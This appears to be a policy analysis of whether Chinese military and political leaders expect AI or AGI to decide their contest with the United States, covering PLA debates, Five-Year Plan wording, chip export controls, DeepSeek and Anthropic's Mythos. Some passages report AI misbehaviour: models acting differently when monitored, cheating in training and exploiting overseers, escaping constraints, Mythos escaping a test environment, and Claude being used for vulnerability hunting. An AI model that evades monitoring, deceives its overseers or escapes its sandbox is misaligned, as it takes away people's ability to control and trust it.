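Enthusiasts in the PLA can cite Engels against Mao. The *PLA Daily* article of 24 October 2026 opened with Engels's claim that technology forces change on reluctant commanders. Zhang Kejin, one of the reporters who visited the Rocket Force brigade, argued similarly in a short commentary on the visit that guns replaced swords and engines replaced horses regardless of what anyone wanted, and that whoever masters a new technology first holds the initiative. Just over two weeks earlier, the same newspaper had used the examples of muskets and tanks to argue that technology is not enough.

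Both pieces use the history selectively. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany made better use of it in 1940, which fits poorly with Zhang's rule. Still, the French army would not have been better off in 1940 without tanks. Organization could decide a war between two armies that both have good AI, but do little for an army that has almost none.

Another reply is that intelligent machines are consistent with Mao's principle. A writer in *PLA Daily* in May 2021 called the contest between algorithms the ultimate duel of human intelligence, because people create the algorithms. The same writer dismissed decisions based on experience alone as slow-witted. This argument keeps Mao's slogan but gives up most of its meaning, since he was talking about millions of people willing to fight, not a few thousand programmers.

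The enthusiasts can also accept that all the obstacles in Bresnick's study are real and treat them as reasons to hurry. Zhang Xicheng does almost exactly this, calling inaction the greatest risk.

The doubters differ in what they would expect if every obstacle disappeared. Most of Bresnick's authors would presumably expect AI to transform war and help the PLA win, since they doubt whether the PLA is ready. The article of 1 October belongs mostly with them, because an army can in principle learn new tactics and reorganise itself. Wang Ronghui doubts AI itself and would still expect human creativity to decide the outcome. Jia and Wang Dong would still expect informatized war, only fought more efficiently.

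Officers who think AI is overrated should want to spend the money on something else, while those who think the PLA isn't ready to use AI will ask for more data, engineers and exercises. A growing list of obstacles could therefore be followed by a larger AI budget.

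## Whether Beijing expects artificial general intelligence to decide the contest

Enthusiasts and doubters in the PLA mostly argue about AI that finds targets, flies drones or drafts plans. The claim that AI will decide the contest assumes much more capable AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A government can want AGI without holding the strong claim, which also requires believing that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead. Leaders who believe this usually expect AGI to improve itself very quickly. Suppose China always stays six months behind the United States. If AI gets 50 per cent better in six months, Chinese systems are two-thirds as good as American ones, a gap China could tolerate. If self-improving AI gets a hundred times better in six months, Chinese systems are a hundredth as good, and the United States might use its lead to stop China from ever catching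 up. The argument that Beijing might use force over Taiwan before America reaches AGI depends on China's leaders holding the strong claim, and so expecting something like the second case.

### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, adds *tongyong*, meaning "general" or "for general use", to *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for AI. The term can mean a machine with the mental range of a person, or just a system that does many jobs, as ChatGPT has since its release.

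William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, think that foreigners make too much of this ambiguity and that both countries are "talking the same endgame". They told *The Diplomat* that the Chinese term came from Pei Wang, who proposed it as a name for the same idea as "AGI", the term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

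This is good evidence about people who write about AI for a living, but weaker evidence about politicians. An official who first came across the term in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed, may never have heard of Wang or Goertzel. Readers therefore have to work out what the term means in each document.

### The term in national policy

The 2017 national AI plan mentions general AI once, listing "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of it among its research topics. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, treats this as a passing mention in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) cites the same phrase as evidence that general intelligence was a "core research target" from the start. What followed fits Chan's reading better. According to ChinaTalk, the "AI megaproject"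 that came out of the plan spread a budget of about $300 million over dozens of small research projects.

In an April 2023 readout, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* (general) AI and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A couple of months later, a *People's Daily* op-ed explained the term. It contrasted specialised AI, which does one task with one set of algorithms, with general AI, which can combine text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to a new task.

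Chan takes the op-ed as a sign that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But in the passage he translates, the writer also calls general AI "strong AI", an older name for machines with human-like intelligence, and likens its way of generalising to a person's. The writer seems to have conflated the two meanings, using a term for human-like intelligence to describe something close to the chatbots of 2023. The op-ed is decent evidence that officials had large language models in mind, but poor evidence that they had considered human-like AI and rejected it.

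The bureaucracy did not respond as if the Politburo had ordered a race to AGI. The industry ministry grouped "AGI" with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces in a funding round. The projects it described would set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 is stronger evidence of interest in artificial general intelligence. It encourages work on AI agents, robots, swarms and "multimodal" AI, which handles images and sound as well as text, and it calls for exploring paths to *tongyong* AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Johanna Costigan still translated this as "general-purpose AI". Zilan Qian disagrees in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, because the plan's next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose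 large models" and uses the same adjective. Such models already exist and only need promoting, so China is presumably looking for paths to something else. Qian's argument is persuasive, and the state news agency Xinhua also translated the phrase in the draft plan as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But one from 2017 used the same Chinese words, so the claim can be true only if they meant something less ambitious then.

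AGI still gets very little space in the plan. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, complains that it gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. In a count for DigiChina, the economist Martin Chorzempa found 52 mentions of AI as a whole, up from six in the 2021 plan. The planners also chose a cautious verb for AGI, "explore", though elsewhere in the document they write of storming "heavily fortified positions". The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, does not mention AGI. By the spring of 2026 AGI was therefore an official research goal, but the planners showed no sign of urgency about reaching it.

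### Why Beijing might not be racing

Chan gives three reasons why Chinese officials don't share Washington's preoccupation with AGI.

The first is **uncertainty about when AGI will arrive** and whether current methods can produce it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, predicted something equivalent to AGI within one to two years. Chinese forecasters have usually expected it later. CNBC (2026) reported that Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034. A senior researcher at DeepSeek warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years. Official plans set dates for adopting AI but not for reaching AGI. A leader who expects AGI in the mid-2030s can expect to have years to build a domestic chip industry first, and has no reason to panic about being a few months behind. A few impressive models could change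 that expectation, though.

Chan's second reason is that people in China don't expect the winner to take all. At an AGI conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. He gave electric cars as an example. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, pointed out that the internet began in America, but China caught up and took the lead in consumer applications.

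This reason matters most here because it contradicts the strong claim. But Yao and Yang are AI experts, not officials, and Chan doesn't quote any official who makes the same argument. Officials may well agree, since they have watched China catch up in one industry after another. But that experience may mislead them, because a country with very advanced AI might be able to sabotage a rival's AI, whereas no country could use its electric cars to stop China from building its own.

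Chan's third reason is that officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. The "AI+" initiative, which aims to get AI into every part of the economy, resembles the "Internet+" initiative of 2015, and as Chan puts it, "Nobody 'won' the internet." The State Council's "AI+" guidelines of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets by spreading smarter phones and office software, without getting any closer to AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, also told a US House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

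ChinaTalk reached a similar conclusion in early 2025, after staging a debate between an imaginary Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and an imaginary Skeptic. It sided with the Skeptic, mainly because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. One of the Skeptic's better examples is Baidu's chatbot, which the company demonstrated in March 2023 but could not release to the public until months later, after regulators had finished their rules and granted a licence. If the government had thought a few months could decide the contest, it probably would not have made Baidu wait. The Believer's best reply was that the government could be cautious and still believe in AGI, since only someone who takes AGI seriously would worry that it might be catastrophic.

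The ChinaTalk debate is nearly two years old, and both it and Chan's essay rely heavily on what officials have not said. Chan doubts that there is a secret programme because a government hiding its interest in AGI would probably stop company founders from talking about it so freely. That is a fair argument against industry-wide secrecy, but it is weaker evidence of what the seven or so men on the Politburo's Standing Committee say to one another. Chan also considers Beijing's conduct, such as whether it buys every American chip it can get.

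### The case that AGI is already central

Jamestown first points to efforts below the national level. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human mental abilities. It was led by Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city issued measures on *tongyong* AI, and Anhui province held a competition with over 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

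As Jamestown points out, China can spread AI through its economy and try to build AGI at the same time. Wide use earns money and political support, which can sustain frontier research. It may also contribute directly to AGI. A CSET report on Wuhan describes how exposing AI to real-world problems in the city supports China's progress towards general AI. Adoption targets are therefore consistent with Beijing wanting both, although Chan treats them as a sign that it wants something other than AGI.

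Chan and Jamestown both cite the Beijing city government's 2023 measures as evidence, and each is partly right. Chan finds that the city uses "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably, and most of the measures do concern computing power, data and applications in fields like medicine, finance and driving. But they also call for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't require. The national plan used nearly the same phrase three years later.

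Jamestown also defines AGI so broadly that almost any Chinese policy on AI would support its argument. It concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, but argues that his speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". It counts the AI agents in the "AI+" guidelines as applied AGI, and treats a ministry's plan to put large models into factories as proof that AGI is part of industrial strategy. Its translations also favor the argument. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to *zhanling xianji*, or seize an early opening. Jamestown translates this as seizing "the decisive opportunity", although the Chinese phrase has no word for "decisive", and elsewhere in the same article translates it as "gaining the upper hand".

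Better evidence comes from Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and heads Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research centre. In *People's Daily* in February 2025, Gao wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Chinese officials routinely apply the second phrase to technologies they want. The first is more informative because it means that a scientist with access to the leadership thought human-like AI was getting closer. However, his laboratory would benefit if the leadership agreed with him.

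Even if Jamestown, Hannas and Chang, and Gao are all correct, they show only that Beijing wants AGI, perhaps badly, not that it expects the first country to build AGI to stay ahead permanently. Jamestown describes a government that pursues research and wide adoption together, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. That would be a surprisingly slow plan for leaders who thought that coming second meant losing permanently.

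### Founders who talk about AGI and officials who rarely do

The heads of Chinese AI companies speak much more openly than officials do. The table gives some of the statements that Chan, ChinaTalk, Qian and CNBC have collected.

| Person | Company | View of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Liang Wenfeng** | DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" |
| **Yang Zhilin** | Moonshot AI | "The only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
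| **Zhang Peng** | Zhipu | The company exists to explore what AGI is, and not only to make money |
| **Eddie Wu** | Alibaba | AGI is a certainty, and superintelligence that improves itself will follow |
| **Yao Shunyu** | Tencent | China should have "a long-term AGI organization" |
| **Robin Li** | Baidu | Today's best AI is far from AGI, and nobody yet knows how to get there |
| **Ren Zhengfei** | Huawei | China uses AI to solve practical problems, while America pursues AGI |

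Some of this is salesmanship. Wu has said that AGI could create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of global output, and Alibaba sells the computing power such an industry would need. Zhang spoke shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. But DeepSeek had no outside investors when Liang set out its goal in 2024, and Yang says he named Moonshot after the ambition to reach AGI.

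Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yan Junjie of MiniMax, two start-ups trying to build AGI, have access to China's leaders. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi in early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's sudden success, and Yan met Li in early 2026. This access did not quickly change policy. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the government's 2025 work report, but the final report promoted "AI+" and the wide use of large models and did not mention AGI. At the meeting with Xi, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats.

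Scientists at universities and state laboratories have probably had more influence than founders. Qian shows that the wording of the Five-Year Plan closely follows the scientists' own. In a 2025 speech about AGI, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua spoke of swarms of agents producing collective intelligence. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued in 2024 that the way to AGI was to combine general and specialised models. Both ideas later appeared in the plan. By Qian's account, Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, act and adjust, among people as well as objects.

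The leadership's views may also shape what scientists tell it. Party functionaries choose the Politburo's lecturers and edit what they say, so Zheng's appearance may only show that his views already suited the leadership. Qian also describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by presenting it as part of "AI+", which would make scientists and officials sound more alike than they are. Officials also hear from scientists with other priorities, such as Gong Ke, who leads an institute on China's AI strategy and says that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand narrative of AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not a convert.

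If Chinese leaders do come to believe in AGI, their idea of it may differ from that of American laboratories, which mostly expect AI to write the software for better AI in a cycle that could move very fast. Many of the Chinese scientists in Qian's study think that intelligence needs a body. In their view, a model would first learn to predict how the physical world responds to its actions, then act through a robot and use the results to correct itself. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this field at Tsinghua in the 1980s, expects AI to reach AGI by interacting first with people, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world.

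A loop that includes robots would run much more slowly than one made only of software, because a robot has to wait for a cup to fall or a weld to cool. It would also favor a country with many factories and cheap robots. Someone who learned about AGI from these scientists would have little reason to expect an American laboratory to take a permanent lead within a single year. Qian suspects that the theory is popular partly because China is short of advanced chips, which gives its researchers a reason to prefer an approach that depends less on them. That preference could weaken if chips became plentiful.

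Chinese laboratories' work does not always match this theory. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Qian notes that neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that builds better AI, although both were working towards something like it. Chinese companies could therefore get close to the fast kind of AGI before their government decides whether it believes in it.

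### What has changed since mid-2026

Foreign analysts have become less sure that Beijing is sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading". In 2026, after the release of strong new Chinese models, another article in The Wire China argued that the idea that China is "not AGI-pilled" had led people to believe, wrongly, that its laboratories had fallen far behind. But the quality of companies' models is little evidence of what the Politburo expects.

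On the eve of Xi's visit to the United States in September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on wide domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer. After the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to President Trump's decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence" by saying that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). The reply was a courtesy to the government that had hosted Xi, and is not evidence that Beijing believes in superintelligence. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026), written in English for foreign readers, asked whether the two powers could compete without their rivalry turning into domination.

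Chinese writing for domestic readers is more informative. In a September essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li wrote that AI is first of all a tool made by people. He noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, had come fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking, and concluded that the gap with the United States was still narrowing. Readers who accept this will find the strong claim harder to believe, because Chinese companies were catching up when American ones were supposed to be pulling away.

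Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, asked in *Guangming Daily* on 5 November what kind of AGI people need. Fan put the English abbreviation after the Chinese term, which leaves little doubt about how to translate it. He compared AGI with steam, electricity and the internet, which he thinks changed society only once people had fitted them into systems of management and accountability. But he also warned that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being monitored, and that a model that learns to cheat in training may go on to exploit the people overseeing it. Neither problem has a close parallel in the history of electricity. Fan thinks that both those chasing higher scores and those calling for a pause focus too much on how capable AGI should be, and that they should first ask whether anyone can observe and restrain it.

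The biggest change came on 16 November in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people intended and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and some observers may treat the article as the journal's own view. But *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

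The strong claim usually depends on an intelligence explosion, and Qing Yuan also writes that advanced agents are already showing signs of continuous self-evolution. But Qing Yuan concludes that the dangers cross borders and that no country can handle them alone, and recommends international cooperation without calling for anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan does worry about countries falling behind, but mainly because the few rich countries that own most large models will write the rules for everyone else. If an explosion produced machines their makers could not control, the country that built them first would have gained nothing it could use against China.

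## How officials and experts read American limits on chips and models

Chinese officials rarely discuss artificial general intelligence in public, but they constantly complain about American limits on AI technology. These complaints are evidence of how Beijing sees AI only where they differ from its complaints about everything else, since any government would be angry if a rival blocked its car or aircraft industry. Paul Triolo came close to treating them as proof that Beijing expects AI to decide the contest when he inferred fear of an "existential threat" from Xi's 2025 remarks on chips.

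### What the United States restricts

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, then mainly Nvidia's A100 and H100. The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and they required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The limits on machines may matter more in the long run, since they make it harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy.

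Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and so stayed under the limit. A year later the US Commerce Department changed how it measured performance and stopped those sales too. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and put about 140 more companies on its trade blacklist. The policy has since loosened for some chips. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is now the best chip China can buy with a licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

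The newest rule, dated 16 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by training models remotely on American chips, as they had been doing in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China now have 90 days to obtain an American licence, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported in Chinese.

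### "Containment, encirclement and suppression"

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the October 2022 rules within a day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that the policy would hurt American firms without stopping China's development.

On 12 December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching national security to justify protectionism. The complaint had little chance of success because the United States insists that each country decides for itself what its security requires, and the WTO's appeals body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019. China probably filed it mostly to put its objections on record. Its legal case relied on general trade rules, such as the ban on most export restrictions, and China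 could have made much the same case about other goods.

Xi made the most authoritative complaint on 6 March 2023, when he told business delegates to China's top political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" and that this had created unprecedentedly severe challenges for the country's development. Xi seldom criticised the United States by name in public, so the remark got a lot of attention. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned of conflict if Washington did not "hit the brakes".

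Commentators often quote Xi's charge of containment in discussions of chips, but it covered five years of worsening relations, which also included tariffs, sanctions and closer American ties with China's neighbours. He was also talking to worried businesspeople after a bad year for the economy, which gave him a reason to stress foreign pressure. If he believed that AI would decide the contest with the United States, he could have called the loss of AI chips the worst part of the containment, but he did not do so in his published remarks.

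The official language had barely changed by November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the new rule on data centres economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and accused Washington of suppressing China's "high-tech industries" in general. The commerce ministry's spokesperson went further and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That threat deserves more attention than Guo's remarks because the commerce ministry runs China's own export controls.

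China has responded more harshly over time, though its rhetoric has not hardened. In 2022 it challenged the US controls at the WTO. In December 2024, one day after new US limits on memory chips, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition. In September 2025 Washington tried to extend its controls to the subsidiaries of every blacklisted Chinese firm. Beijing responded with worldwide controls on products containing Chinese rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets. Within weeks the two sides agreed to a one-year truce, according to *A Confident Beijing Welcomes President Trump*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

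China responded most strongly to a rule that affected companies in many industries, which suggests that Beijing cares about more than AI. But the response may have been stronger simply because Beijing had learned by 2025 how much pressure it could exert with rare earths.

### What Chinese experts think the controls are for

The official Chinese position, that the United States wants to stop China's rise as a whole, is also common among experts close to the government. There is evidence for this view. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said in a speech that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He said that leadership in biotechnology and clean energy was also a matter of national security. American officials later insisted that they were protecting a "small yard" with a "high fence" and did not want to hold back China's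 economy, but Sullivan's speech gave Chinese analysts reason to doubt them.

Washington says the controls are mainly about the PLA. When it announced them, the Commerce Department mentioned weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and surveillance of Chinese citizens. Chinese officials can't easily accept this explanation, because it would justify the controls. On 12 November 2026 a journalist asked Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to China's defence industry, had bought several H200 chips. Mao said she did not know about the case, and did not argue that the university's work was civilian. She repeated that America was overstretching national security and unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*,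 2026).

A Chinese sceptic could reasonably argue that the American controls seem aimed at China's economy rather than its military. A laboratory needs only a few chips, which are easy to smuggle, to run software that picks out targets, whereas a company needs tens of thousands to train a frontier model. The controls are therefore much better at stopping the company than the laboratory. An American official could reply that frontier models are themselves becoming weapons, an argument that was weak in 2022 but became much stronger in 2026.

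Other Chinese experts think the controls help China by forcing its companies to buy from one another. In September 2025 Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, urged Asian countries to stop depending on American graphics chips for AI. In March 2026 an analyst told *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party, that Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional". Chinese chip designers benefit from this view, since they may win sales when Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips.

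Companies that build models have the opposite interest. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Wei and Liang could both be right, because a policy that gives Huawei customers can also leave DeepSeek short of computing power. Liang's statement is better evidence of the harm the controls do, since he gained nothing obvious by admitting a weakness.

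Officials combine these views to suit their audience. They tell Washington that the controls do serious harm and the Chinese public that the controls will fail. These messages conflict, since losing chips that China could do without would hardly be a mortal danger.

### How DeepSeek changed the tone

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 worked through hard problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. It put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

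The reaction to DeepSeek in China was euphoric. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek might be an achievement on the scale of "national destiny". On 7 March Foreign Minister Wang Yi told journalists at the annual session of China's parliament, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". In June Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told *People's Daily* there was no need to worry about chips. He conceded that Huawei's best chips were a generation behind America's, but said better mathematics and large clusters of chips could compensate.

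Officials were now saying that American pressure made China stronger, though two years earlier Xi had spoken of challenges of unprecedented severity. The outcome of the fight over rare earths added to their confidence. CSIS judged that Trump's retreat confirmed Beijing's belief that it could successfully resist him.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed. The company used Nvidia's H800 chips, which were designed to be legal under the 2022 rules and which Washington banned from sale to China in October 2023. Its success therefore showed that the first version of the controls had a large loophole. It did not show whether a Chinese company could do as well under the later rules, and Liang's complaint about chips suggests that he wasn't sure. Xi's call for self-reliance in April 2025, three months after the excitement over DeepSeek began, shows that he did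 not think the problem was solved.

DeepSeek's success matters mostly because it showed Chinese leaders how short an American lead can be. A small company had nearly matched the world's best reasoning model within months, using worse chips. Anyone who took this as the pattern for AI would expect other American leads to be short too, and so would doubt the strong claim.

### Mythos and the fear of exclusion

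Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, raised doubts about that lesson. Anthropic reported that the model had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used piece of video software, and had escaped from a restricted test environment. The company judged Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase but no Chinese companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

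Anthropic already had a bad reputation among Chinese nationalists. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and in 2025 the company cut off Chinese-controlled firms. Some people in China call its model Claude the "anti-China AI". Chinese programmers use Claude even though it is officially unavailable there. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions to the Mythos model, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". An op-ed in GeekPark, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, defended Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an joked that half of the people in his field should jump into a river. He thought Mythos would let people without much skill carry out attacks that used to take experts months, and that it made sense to let large companies prepare first.

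The most pessimistic article came from Founder Park, GeekPark's publication for company founders. It argued that the leading laboratories had until then made money by selling their best models to everyone, which let competitors study each new model and train their own on its answers, a practice known as distillation. A company with a model like Mythos might earn more by keeping it private and charging for protection from the attacks the model made possible. Competitors would then have nothing to copy and would struggle even to learn how the best models worked. Founder Park called the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up "an illusory assumption".

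This argument comes closer to the strong claim than the official complaints about chips do, because it gives a reason why a lead might last. But Founder Park was writing about business and did not say that day was certain to come. It hoped that AI would advance slowly enough for companies to keep needing public customers.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about national security. Mythos had already found serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use. The firms in Project Glasswing would learn about such flaws quickly and fix them, while Chinese firms would have to find them on their own. The analysts also expected the gap in security technology to widen and be hard to close "in the short term".

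Their argument needs correcting because much of this software is open source, so Chinese firms can install a fix as soon as its developers publish it. The danger comes before then, while the members of Project Glasswing know about a flaw and Chinese firms do not. If an American intelligence agency also had the model, it could use that time to break in.

A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Chinese think tanks sometimes sound out foreigners for the government, so officials may have prompted the request, but it could equally have been one researcher's idea.

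Chinese officials seem to have been divided at first over Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion held before Xi and Trump met in May, one speaker relayed accounts from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. By these accounts, some officials dismissed Mythos as a new kind of hacking, a problem China had handled for years, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it.

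In June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations expressed the alarm in more political terms. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), he called the release of Mythos to selected users "an exclusive AI club" and an escalation of "technological containment". He combined the new grievance about models with the older one about chips, writing that China's national security would face "grave threats" if it were cut off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards all at once. Li also thought that Mythos gave the leading country something close to a monopoly of digital power. But he called the moment a "strategic juncture" for breaking Western monopolies, which implies that he did not think the American lead was permanent.

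Li published the article in English on a website about US-China relations, so he was partly writing for Americans. He also told them that China did not see itself as a strategic competitor in AI, which is hard to reconcile with what Xi tells Chinese scientists.

By August, Bloomberg had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and similar American models as potential offensive weapons. Washington had by then cut off foreign access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, so excluding China was no longer only Anthropic's choice. The Next Web's account of the Bloomberg report says officials resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use the model for ordinary purposes. A closer summary in Ukrainian, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos* (2026), says only that they questioned why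 the company refused. Both accounts say Beijing was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions on American AI firms, to use only if Washington moved first.

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and with Xi due in Washington in seven weeks, an official who wanted better terms had a reason to let Americans know that China was worried. But in September Chen Yixin put similar fears in writing under his own name. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, to which Li's think tank belongs. He listed six major risks from AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in large numbers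 and carry out complex attacks automatically, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

Chen did not accuse anyone of having used the models against China. The first risk he raised was the use of AI to spread political rumours and "incite confrontational sentiments", rather than hacking. His ministry would gain money and influence if the leadership took the danger seriously, and he did not mention China's own hacking. Even so, a minister's naming of two foreign products in an official journal is much stronger evidence than anonymous sources or a think tank's article in English.

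Chinese users have not been completely shut out of American models. Just before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chinese companies were also catching up. In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.

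If a Chinese company built its own Mythos, Beijing would have to decide, as Anthropic did, how widely to release it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. One ChinaTalk writer thought a staged release, first to ministries and trusted companies, was by far the most likely outcome, while another thought the state would probably keep the model secret. Either choice would make it harder for Chinese officials to call Project Glasswing a violation of openness, and would show that they considered such a model too valuable or too dangerous to share.

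Some Chinese engineers already think about what a permanent American lead would mean. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for AI chips at DeepSeek, published a blog post in September that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) recounts that Liu asked readers to imagine society if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI "forever". He suggested that a few companies would hold most of the resources while everyone else made do with weak AI. He wanted to prevent this by supplying the best AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, so he evidently thought it was still preventable.

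### What the talks produced

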